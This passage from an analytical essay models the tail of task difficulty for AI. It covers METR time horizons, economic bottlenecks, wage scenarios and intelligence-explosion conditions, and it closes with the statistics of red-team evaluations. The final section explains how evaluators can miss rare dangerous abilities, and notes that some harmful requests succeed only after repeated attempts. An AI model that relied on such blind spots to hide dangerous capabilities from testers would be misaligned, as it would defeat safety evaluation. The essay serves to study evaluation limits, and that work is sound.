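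Checking is also slower in driving. Once someone has stated a theorem correctly in Lean, a computer can confirm a proof of it, however the model found it. No comparable test can certify a car before it goes on the road, so its developers have to infer its safety from a very large number of miles. A software change may make some of the earlier evidence out of date.

Remote assistance gives a car something like a second attempt, but only if the car detects that it needs help. Koopman warns that AI systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A remote assistant may also need tens of seconds to understand what is happening. A car on a quiet street can usually stop and wait that long, but stopping on a freeway can be dangerous. This may help explain why freeways remain harder for driverless services than city streets, even though their layout is simpler.

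Mathematics and driving also require very different success rates. OpenAI's model made history by getting results on 9% of the problems it tried. A taxi service that completed 9% of its journeys would be useless, and even beating human drivers on average may not be enough. Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that lower total harm is only a starting point. California's decision is consistent with this, since it followed an incident in which, by Waymo's account, nobody was hurt.

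The mathematical results are therefore better evidence about difficulty. They show that the cost of a solution varies by a factor of at least about a thousand, and that many famous problems were not in the extreme tail for AI. They also depend on AI being able to retry without penalty and have its answers checked reliably, so they don't show that it could handle equally hard cases in work that allows neither. The slow spread of driverless cars is mostly evidence about the harm errors can do, because even a thin tail of surprises could keep a car off the road if each mistake might kill someone.

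Companies could measure the tail in driving more directly by recording every situation in which a car needed help, including those that ended safely, and sorting them by kind. If new kinds kept appearing almost as often after a billion miles as after a hundred million, Koopman's second car would be the better model. If the same few dozen kinds accounted for nearly all of these situations, engineers could find and fix most of the remaining problems.

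## How does the shape of the tail change a forecast of AI capability?

The share of work that AI will be able to do on a future date depends on the tail of task lengths and on how fast AI progresses to longer tasks. A forecaster can combine the two because the time horizon measures AI's progress in the same unit as task length.

### How fast the time horizon is growing

On METR's current task suite, the best models' 50% time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 (95% confidence interval: 162 to 223 days). Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days (107 to 161), according to METR estimates used in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 a year at the slower rate and 6.9 at the faster rate.

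The faster rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. It suggested that the speed-up came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. AI companies could expand this training very quickly while it used little of their computing power. The post predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of that computing power.

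The doubling time does not depend much on how METR timed its tasks. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and for failed human attempts in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, equal to 1.2 doublings or about five months at the faster rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

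Nobody knows the current horizon precisely. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and when it launched the current suite, it acknowledged that the latest models already failed relatively few of the tasks (METR, 2026). METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or 1.3 years of progress at the faster rate. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after the Opus 4.6 result, that already seemed much too conservative.

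METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A forecast based on the software trend therefore predicts progress on work whose results are easy to check.

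Horizons inside AI companies also appear much shorter than METR's trend suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real research work would be 1.8 years behind the benchmark at the faster rate. Naam also found that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, but four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate.

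### From the horizon to the work that is left

Tadepalli converts the time horizon into a share of work using four assumptions:

- The time a skilled person needs is the only thing that makes a task hard for AI.
- A model can do every task up to its time horizon h and no task beyond it.
- Tasks count in proportion to the hours they take.
- Above some length h₀, the hours follow a power law with index k.

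If B is the share of all working hours in tasks longer than h₀, then

share of hours still beyond the AI = B × (h/h₀)^(−k).

B and h₀ cancel when we compare two dates. If the horizon doubles every D days, the share of work left after t days is 2^(−kt/D) times the share left at the start. Each doubling therefore removes the same fraction of the remaining work, which halves every D/k days but never reaches zero. With a doubling time of 131 days, the remaining work halves every 100 days under Tadepalli's preferred index of k = 1.31, and every 385 days under the index of 0.34 implied by GDPval.

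Only the last assumption specifies a power law, and we can replace it. If the hours are lognormal instead, the share beyond the AI is

1 − Φ((ln h − μ)/σ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log task length, weighted by hours. Each doubling of h adds 0.69/σ to the number in the outer brackets, so the horizon moves out along a normal curve at a steady pace. The tail of a normal curve shrinks faster the further out one goes, so each doubling removes a larger fraction of what is left than the one before. With the spread of METR's tasks, σ = 1.9, the first doubling from 16 hours removes 29% of the remaining work and the seventh removes 63%.

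With a truncated tail, a forecast can give a date when AI will be able to do every task. If no task is longer than M hours, an AI with a horizon of h hours can do everything after its horizon doubles log₂(M/h) more times. Going from 16 hours to a ceiling of 80,000 hours, the length of a career, takes 12.3 doublings, which would take 4.4 years at the faster rate and 6.6 at the slower. The date is not very sensitive to the ceiling, since making the longest task ten times as long adds only 3.3 doublings, or between 1.2 and 1.8 years.

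### From 16 hours to a working year

The horizon must double seven times to grow from 16 hours to about 2,000 hours, a working year. That would take 2.5 years at the faster rate and about 3.75 years at the slower. If the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach 2,000 hours between late 2028 and early 2030.

The table shows how much work would still be out of reach by then, as a percentage of the total hours in tasks longer than 16 hours. Tadepalli does not work through this case. The figures are a new calculation that applies the formulas above to the indices and quartiles from the section on human working times.

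| Time horizon | Power law, k = 1.31 | Lognormal, σ = 1.9 | Power law, k = 0.34 | Power law, k = 0.34, with a ceiling of 2,048 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 64 hours | 16% | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| 256 hours | 2.6% | 14% | 39% | 24% |
| 1,024 hours | 0.4% | 2.7% | 24% | 6% |
| 2,048 hours | 0.2% | 1.0% | 19% | 0% |

The lognormal leaves more than five times as much work as the power law with index 1.31. A lognormal tail is eventually thinner than any power law tail, but this one does not fall below that power law until the horizon reaches about 38,000 hours, or nineteen working years. The amounts of work left by the two power laws differ by a factor of about 110.

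Over this range, the measured width of the distribution matters more than the type of curve. Width also matters when comparing lognormals. Fitting σ to the median and 90th percentile of METR's tasks, instead of their quartiles, gives 2.0 and leaves 3% of the work. A lognormal fitted to GDPval's quartiles has a σ of only 1.03 and leaves less than a millionth of the work, although the power law derived from the same dataset's few very long tasks leaves 19%.

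All these figures extrapolate well beyond the data. The longest task in Tadepalli's METR sample took 18.5 hours. Tasks longer than 4 hours account for 74% of the sample's hours, and tasks longer than 8 hours account for 37%, so doubling the horizon from 4 to 8 hours halves the remaining work. If every later doubling also halved it, seven doublings would leave 0.8% of the work remaining at the start. But the sample lacks many of the longest tasks, so the true figure could easily be higher.

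### Will each doubling take as long as the last?

METR found that an exponential fitted its horizons for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date. It also rejected an S-shaped curve that levels off, because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. Such a curve looks like an exponential before growth slows, and small changes in the data can then put its estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

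These comparisons included few models from the period of faster growth. The shorter doubling time since 2023 could mean that growth is faster than exponential, or that reinforcement learning caused a one-time increase in the growth rate.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so part of the speed-up could also come from the scale. But growth did not slow once models had passed that range. The best horizon doubled 3.6 times in about a year, from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, would be 2.4 doublings.

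The main argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

Suppose each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 131 days. The doublings take 131, 118, 106 days and so on. Although there are infinitely many of them, they take only 131/0.1 = 1,310 days in total. The horizon would therefore become infinite after 3.6 years, and no tasks would remain beyond it, even if the tail follows a power law.

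The argument doesn't show when the acceleration starts, and a forecaster may not need an infinite horizon. If the longest real task is a career's work, an exponentially growing horizon reaches it in about twelve doublings. The growth law matters most when the tail is heavy, because an AI then needs many more doublings to finish the work. The next table shows how many years an AI with a 16-hour horizon would take to reach 99% of the hours now beyond it.

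| Each doubling takes | Power law, k = 1.31 | Lognormal, σ = 1.9 | Power law, k = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 3.1 years |
| the same time, 131 days | 1.8 years | 2.5 years | 7.0 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 2.2 years | 3.4 years | 19.5 years |

The choice of growth law changes the forecast by less than a year with the thinner power law, but by more than sixteen years with the heavier one. A forecaster who believes in a heavy tail therefore has to be much surer about how the horizon will grow.

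Published forecasts show the same sensitivity. A model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to set it. A member of the group replied that exponential growth gave 2035 under that member's other assumptions, and that slower growth could delay the date indefinitely.

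The group has since made its forecasts much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

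They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If AI speeds up AI research more as it improves, horizons should grow faster than exponentially. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and the estimate covers only one company's current speed-up. The forecast depends on whether the speed-up keeps growing.

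### Why a demand for reliability acts like a heavier tail

Tadepalli's formula also assumes a sharp threshold between the tasks a model can and cannot do, but METR's success curve falls gradually, with a slope β between about 0.6 and 1 for recent models.

On that curve, a model's 99% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, is shorter than its 50% horizon by a factor of 99^(1/β). That factor is 99 when β is 1 and about 2,100 when β is 0.6. Epoch AI made the same point in 2025, when the best model's 50% horizon was about an hour and its 99% horizon was under a minute.

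After the seven doublings in the example, the 50% horizon is 2,048 hours, but the 99% horizon is 21 hours with β = 1 and about one hour with β = 0.6. If task lengths follow the lognormal with METR's spread, tasks longer than 2,048 hours account for 0.5% of all working hours, tasks longer than 21 hours for 43%, and tasks longer than one hour for 92%. Requiring 99% reliability instead of 50% therefore leaves far more work beyond the horizon on any given date, as a heavier tail would.

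If β stays the same as AI improves, this demand delays every milestone by a fixed number of doublings without changing the tail index. The delay is 6.6 doublings (2.4 to 3.6 years) if β = 1, and 11 doublings (4 to 6 years) if β = 0.6.

The resemblance to a heavier tail becomes exact if we count failures instead of setting a reliability target. For tasks of length T much shorter than the horizon h, METR's curve has a failure rate of about (T/h)^β, so doubling the horizon multiplies that rate by 2^(−β). Under a power law with index k, doubling the horizon multiplies the hours in tasks beyond it by 2^(−k). The total hours in failed tasks eventually shrink at the slower of these two rates, roughly as h^(−k) or h^(−β), whichever has the smaller index.

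With k = 1.31 and a β of 1 or less, β is the smaller index. Most of the remaining failures then come from tasks shorter than the horizon, and the tail of task lengths no longer determines how fast failures decline. The table shows the hours in failed tasks after the horizon doubles seven times from 16 hours, as a share of the hours in failed tasks at the start. It assumes that task lengths follow a power law from four hours upward and that β stays constant.

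| Tail index k | Sharp threshold | β = 1 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.31 | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.34 | 19% | 23% | 30% |

With the thinner tail, a realistic success curve leaves 11 to 57 times as much failed work as the sharp threshold does. This is a bigger change than the one from replacing the power law with the lognormal in the earlier example. With the heavier tail, the success curve makes much less difference, because long tasks already cause most of the failures.

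The delay could grow if β falls as models improve. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon had recently grown more slowly than the 50% horizon. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose about twelvefold, but the 99% horizon implied by the models' fitted curves fell from about 40 seconds to about 20 seconds.

The newer model is probably not actually less reliable on short tasks. METR's curve has only two parameters, so unexpected successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve and lower its estimate for short ones. The comparison mainly shows that extending a curve fitted around 50% cannot give a 99% horizon.

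METR does not publish 99% horizons. To measure them, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. METR expects the true trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar over the longer period.

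People do not reach 99% on long tasks either. Epoch AI notes that METR's contractors succeeded on only about half of the hour-long tasks, partly because some gave up early. The success rate needed depends on the job. If a mistake does little harm and a checker can catch it, as with a proof in Lean, 50% is often enough, and year-long tasks are seven doublings from a 16-hour horizon. If each mistake does serious harm and is hard to detect, so that the job requires 99%, the same tasks are almost fourteen doublings away with β = 1, which would take between 4.9 and 7.3 years.

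## What does the tail mean for the automation of work and of AI research?

A restaurant whose robots cook instantly can still serve only as many meals as its waiters can carry. Economists call cooking and serving complements, because more of one is worth little without more of the other. If most tasks in an economy are complements, the few that AI cannot do limit how much the economy can produce.

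### How much the last tasks hold back

The *elasticity of substitution*, η, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If η is 1 or more, unlimited output from some tasks makes total output unlimited. If η is below 1, the other tasks set a ceiling. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate this ceiling for an economy in which machines do most tasks in unlimited quantities and people do the remaining share f:

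highest possible output ÷ original output = f^(−1/(1−η)).

If people still do a fraction f of the tasks, automation raises output in two ways. Automated tasks stop being bottlenecks, which multiplies output by f^(−η/(1−η)). The people who used to do them can also move to the remaining tasks, which gives each of those 1/f times as much labour and multiplies output by another 1/f. With η = 0.5, output can rise at most fourfold when people still do half the tasks, 100-fold when they do a tenth, and 10,000-fold when they do a hundredth.

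The gains are much smaller if people don't move to the tasks that remain. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks "weak links" and consider machines that do a third of the economy's work, measured by cost, with infinite productivity. With η = 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth if workers don't move. If the people and machines that had done this work moved to the other two thirds, the formula above would give a rise of about 78%.

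The result also depends on whether tasks are complements. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* calculates that, without bottlenecks, automating 13% of tasks would be enough for explosive growth. With bottlenecks, growth trails off unless AI takes over new tasks fast enough. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, US studies of capital and labour put η between 0.45 and 0.87. Bottlenecks therefore seem likely, but their strength is very uncertain.

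The tail index determines how quickly the ceiling rises. With η = 0.5 and the hour-weighted index of 1.31 that Tadepalli estimated from METR's tasks, each doubling of the time horizon raises the ceiling about sixfold. With the index of 0.34 implied by GDPval, it raises the ceiling by only 60%.

Weak links do not delay harm in the same way. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damaging one link can break a whole chain, so an AI that is superhuman only at software could still do great harm by hacking the financial system.

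### A race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) build a model in which the tail determines what happens to wages. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs to do the task. Machines can do every task below some level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. People can do any task. The tasks are complements, with η = 0.5 in the simulations.

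Automation has two opposite effects on wages. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of work that only people can do. But it also pushes workers into fewer tasks. Once the ratio of tasks machines can do to tasks only people can do exceeds the ratio of capital to labour, there are too many workers for the human-only tasks. Some workers then have to compete with machines, and wages fall to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

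With the simulated economy's starting capital, this happens when machines can do 82% of tasks. Wages then fall to about 36% of their initial level. Investment can prevent the fall, because more capital makes labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Korinek and Suh simulated this in four scenarios. Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do every task people can.

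| Scenario | Task complexity | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Power law; machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise almost as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | Bounded; machines can do everything after 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Bounded; machines can do everything after 5 years | Growth takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
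| Bout of automation | Mixture of a bounded distribution and a power law | Grows as capital builds up | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

In the last scenario, AI quickly takes over most tasks but leaves a long tail of very hard ones. Wages collapse because investment cannot keep up with automation, then recover once there is enough capital to make workers for the remaining tasks scarce. A heavy tail can therefore protect wages in the long run, but they can still stay low for years before they recover.

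### How heavy must the tail be for wages to keep rising?

With a power-law tail, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks at a steady rate, equal to the tail index times the growth rate of what machines can do. Korinek and Suh prove that the outcome depends on how this rate compares with how fast the economy can build up capital. Their parameters give the following thresholds:

- If the share shrinks by up to 9% a year, wages grow at twice that rate.
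- Between 9% and 18% a year, wages still grow, but faster automation slows them down.
- Above 18% a year, wages eventually collapse and never recover.

The following rough calculation applies these thresholds to the time horizon, which Korinek and Suh did not do. METR's two growth rates for the horizon are about 129% and 193% a year, continuously compounded. At these rates, even with the heavy tail implied by GDPval, the work AI cannot do would shrink by 44% to 66% a year, far above the 18% limit. For wages to keep rising, the hour-weighted index would have to be below about 0.14 at the slower rate and 0.09 at the faster one. No fit to human working times has given an index that low.

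The calculation shows that a tail can be heavy by a statistician's standards and still be far too thin to protect wages. It is not a wage forecast, because the time horizon mostly measures software tasks, firms take time to adopt what AI can do, and Korinek and Suh chose their parameters to illustrate the model.

If the tail is lognormal or truncated and progress is exponential, wages in this model always collapse eventually, because the rate at which the share shrinks keeps rising past any limit. That rate can stay low forever only if the tail is a power law or heavier.

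Even a power law may not be enough to keep wages growing. When Korinek and Suh added to their model a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that receives a tenth of income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peaked after about ten years and fell to the level of machines' earnings after 25 years. Society could also create a tail by reserving some jobs for people, such as judge or priest. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines can do everything.

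### What past automation suggests

Korinek and Suh assumed their distributions, while Jones and Tonetti used history. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over. For American private business, the share of tasks left to people fell from 67% in 1950 to 45% in 1975, 28% in 2000 and 19% in 2023. The share fell steadily, by 1.6% to 1.9% a year, as it would if task difficulty had a power-law tail and machines improved exponentially.

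Jones and Tonetti's model implies a very heavy power-law tail, with an index of 0.29. Near the hard end, the productivity of machines relative to people is proportional to the share of still harder tasks raised to the power 3.46. The share of tasks for which machines must improve more than D-fold is therefore proportional to D^(−1/3.46), or about D^(−0.29). This index describes machine productivity, not task length, so its closeness to GDPval's 0.34 is a coincidence. The evidence behind it is also weak, because Jones and Tonetti chose the form of the curve before fitting it and call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement".

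They then simulated three long-run outcomes, in which 3% of tasks always need people, machines can eventually do every task, or the share that needs people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth is nearly the same in all three for the next 75 years, reaching only about 2.5% by 2075. For decades, we could therefore learn almost nothing about the tail from growth statistics. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth in the three cases diverges much sooner, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

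The slower simulation assumes that machines improve 3.6% a year faster than people at each task, while AI's time horizon has been growing nearly sevenfold a year. The two rates measure different things, but the gap is a good reason to doubt that the historical pace will continue.

### Could a wide spread of difficulty slow everything down?

Erdil and Besiroglu examined the objection that automation will be too gradual to cause explosive growth, which they defined as output growing by more than 30% a year. If some tasks need many orders of magnitude more computing power or data than others, AI might automate the easy ones decades before the hard ones. Even a 10,000-fold rise in output would not be explosive if it took 80 years. They thought robotics was the most plausible cause of such a delay.

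They gave two reasons to think the objection is probably wrong. Detailed studies of AI progress had suggested that full automation would need at most about ten orders of magnitude more training computation than the first noticeable economic effects. They expected better hardware, better algorithms and more spending to close that gap fairly quickly, in roughly 30 to 40 years at the slowest.

Progress since then has been fast enough to support this. Tadepalli uses estimates that training compute for leading models grew about 4.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms had the same effect as a further 3.6-fold increase each year. Together, these amount to 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. If both rates have held since 2023, AI has crossed more than a third of a ten-order gap, and crossing all of it would take a little over eight years in total.

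That pace depends on rapidly rising investment. If spending stopped growing, computing power would grow only as its price fell, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the price halves every 2.5 years. Crossing the gap would then take about 15 years with the same algorithmic progress. But one study Tadepalli cites found that most gains from better algorithms appear only when models get bigger, leaving just 9% a year that doesn't depend on scale. In that pessimistic case, crossing the gap would take over 60 years, well beyond Erdil and Besiroglu's limit.

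The ten orders of magnitude are also a modelling assumption, not a measurement of the hardest tasks. If the computing power needed per task follows a power law, the share of tasks left undone depends on the index, which nobody has measured. Increasing the available computing power by ten orders of magnitude would leave 1% of the original tasks undone with an index of 0.2, and 10% with an index of 0.1.

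Their other reason is that the last tasks are the most valuable. Suppose machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year. With η = 0.5, the ceiling on output quadruples each time the share of tasks left to humans halves. Going from 100% to 50% takes 50 years, while going from 2% to 1% takes one. Growth would become extremely fast at the end, even if the whole process were slow. But this assumes that the last few percentage points take no longer than the first few, which someone who believes in a heavy tail would deny.

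### Two conditions for AI research to speed itself up

AI research is also made up of tasks, and AI can now do many of them. Tadepalli asks when this could cause a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress keeps accelerating even though computing power and the number of human researchers stay fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues that such an explosion requires two kinds of improvement.

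*Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much research AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, AI does its tasks faster and faster, but the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace of research. The total amount of AI labour doesn't grow if only capability improves, because the same computing power has to cover more tasks.

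New ideas also get harder to find, so each advance takes more research than the last. Tadepalli therefore measures the *return* on improvements in efficiency and in capability. The return is the number of times efficiency, or the capability ceiling set by the human-only tasks, doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1. If either is lower, the research effort needed eventually grows faster than the effort that progress makes available.

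The tail index enters through capability:

capability return = (k × s × growth of the time horizon) / ((1 − η) × growth of research effort).

Here k is the hour-weighted tail index, and s is the share of the horizon's growth that comes from better software instead of more computing power. The top line is the rate at which better software shrinks human-only work. Dividing this rate by 1 − η gives the growth of the ceiling, as in the formula at the start of this section.

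Tadepalli's preferred values are k = 1.31, s = 0.46 and η = 0.61, with the natural log of the horizon growing by 1.93 a year and that of research effort by 0.86. These values give a capability return of 3.45. The efficiency return is 1.07, so efficiency looks like the more likely bottleneck.

Both figures are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. The 95% interval was 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return and 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of draws, but Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the chosen ranges. Learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a draw leads to an explosion, while learning the exact tail index would remove only 2%.

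### What a heavier tail does to the result

The 2% is small partly because Tadepalli didn't simulate very heavy tails. The simulated index ranged from 0.52 to 1.87. With the other inputs at their preferred values, the index would have to be below about 0.38 to bring the capability return below 1 and block an explosion by itself.

GDPval's hour-weighted index of 0.34 could make capability the tighter constraint. Tadepalli does not calculate the return for this index, but putting it into the formula gives about 0.9, which is below both 1 and the efficiency return.

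In approximate new calculations with the index fixed at 0.34 and Tadepalli's ranges for everything else, the capability return exceeds 1 in about 27% of the simulation's draws instead of 85%, and both returns exceed 1 in about 17% instead of 49%. If the index ranges from 0.34 to 1.87 instead, the tail's share of the uncertainty rises from 2% to roughly 7%. The tail would then no longer be negligible, though efficiency progress would still matter much more.

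It's hard to say which index suits AI research. Most of GDPval's tasks are unlike AI research, and halving the length of its longest task would raise the capability return to 1.6. METR's tasks are much closer to AI research, but the sample used for the 1.31 estimate lacks most of the long tasks. The evidence therefore supports a wider range than Tadepalli used, but it doesn't establish that capability is the bottleneck.

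The shape of the tail also matters, because the capability condition can fail permanently only if the tail is a power law or heavier. For a lognormal with the same spread as METR's tasks, the same formula gives a return of about 1.1 at a horizon of 16 hours and about 4 at one working year. A truncated tail would also satisfy the condition eventually, as AI approached the longest tasks.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments, which could be a separate bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. When they counted all research computing, they got an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means labour can replace computing power easily. When they considered experiments at the scale of the largest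 models, they got about zero, which means extra researchers would achieve little without more computing power. If the second estimate is right, an intelligence explosion could stall even with a thin tail and rapid efficiency gains.

Other economists build their models from similar parts. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Two METR researchers and seven other economists wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the estimates "very loose" but says an extended and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. The most uncertain link is the extent to which better models speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

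### Improvements within reach

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) gives research its own distribution of difficulty, treating possible improvements to an AI system as apples at different heights on a tree. People can reach all the apples, but slowly, while AI agents quickly pick every apple up to a certain height and none above it. Each new generation of agents therefore brings a burst of progress that soon runs out. Running more copies of the same agent doesn't help, because they all reach the same apples.

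If the improvements also make the next generation of agents more capable, progress can sustain itself, provided each doubling of the time horizon yields enough improvements to cause more than one doubling in the next generation. At any moment, this depends on how many improvements are slightly too hard for the current agents, not on how far the tail extends. If improvements become scarcer at higher difficulty, progress could accelerate for several generations and then stall.

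Early in 2026, agents were mostly finding easy improvements. The researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model, and around 20 of them helped, making training about 11% faster. In a public contest to train a similar model as quickly as possible, a new training method called Muon, invented by humans, cut the time by 21%, while two contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1% each. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent's work on such problems is worth between a week and a month of a professional's time.

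These examples fit the model, but they show which improvements the agents could reach at one moment, not how many were beyond them. Cunningham and Shetty also quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had helped solve about fifty of Erdős's problems, mostly the easiest, and that some 600 remained. Tao expected the next big advance in the models to lead to a few more solutions. Newer models solved hundreds of open problems within months, so an estimate of what is beyond AI's reach can quickly go out of date.

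## Can evaluations find rare, dangerous abilities?

A forecast of automation depends on the tasks AI cannot yet do. But a test for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a weapon, may miss an ability that a model already has because the model shows it too rarely.

An ability can be rare in two ways. One model might be able to break into only one computer system in 10,000, but succeed there on every attempt. Another might be able to break into any system, but succeed on only one attempt in 10,000. An evaluator who picks a random system and tries once has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a break-in from either model. Trying the same system repeatedly will eventually expose the second model, but will expose the first only if the evaluator happened to pick a system it can break into.

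Real models lie between these extremes. Agents tend to pass or fail a given task consistently, like the first model. But in the repeated-attempt data that Schaeffer and colleagues studied, some harmful requests worked only after many tries.

### What a run of failures rules out

If a model succeeds on a share p of all possible tests, the chance that it fails all n randomly chosen tests is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this 95% upper limit the *rule of three*.

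A model that failed all 228 tasks in METR's suite could still succeed on up to 1.3% of similar tasks. An evaluator would need about 30,000 tests without a success to rule out a success rate of one in 10,000. Both figures use the rule of three, which says that if no test succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about three divided by the number of tests. The rule is slightly too cautious for small samples. For no events in 20 trials it gives 15%, while *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on AI evaluation, gives the exact limit as 13.9%.

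Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result, one with no harmful answers, should change someone's mind about whether a model gives harmful answers at some rate p or at half that rate. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark, favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1 if p is 1%, but by only 1.3 to 1 if p is one in 1,000. If p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful answer shift the odds by less than a factor of two.

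The tests also have to be independent. If a model fails 100 attempts at each of ten tasks, the 1,000 failures cover only ten tasks. The model could still be able to do up to 26% of tasks.

### Failures nobody has seen yet

A model can also fail in ways that its evaluators never thought of. During the Second World War, the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how often something entirely new will turn up. *Good–Turing estimation* needs only the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once:

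chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

To see why, suppose a kind of failure occurs with probability p in each conversation. The chance that it is absent from the first n conversations and appears in the next is p(1 − p)^n. The chance that it appears exactly once in n conversations is np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing the second expression by n gives almost the first, and the same holds when each expression is summed over all kinds of failure.

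Suppose reviewers find 200 failures in 10,000 test conversations, and 30 kinds of failure appear only once. The chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is then about 0.3%. Many one-off failures suggest a heavy tail. In Koopman's road-testing example, nearly every kind of surprise met by the car with 100,000 rare kinds would appear only once, so the estimate would correctly show that almost all the danger remained.

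Even with a perfect sample, the method's estimate applies only to the next conversation, not to the next billion. It also counts trivial and catastrophic failures equally, and its result depends on how finely the reviewers sort the failures. If they have found no failures, the estimate is zero, and the rule of three is a better guide to how common undetected failures might be.

### Testing on real conversations

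Both rules assume that the tests are a random sample of the situations that matter. METR's tasks are not a random sample of opportunities to do harm, so the 1.3% limit applies only to other tasks that METR might have written. A malicious user won't pick opportunities at random either.

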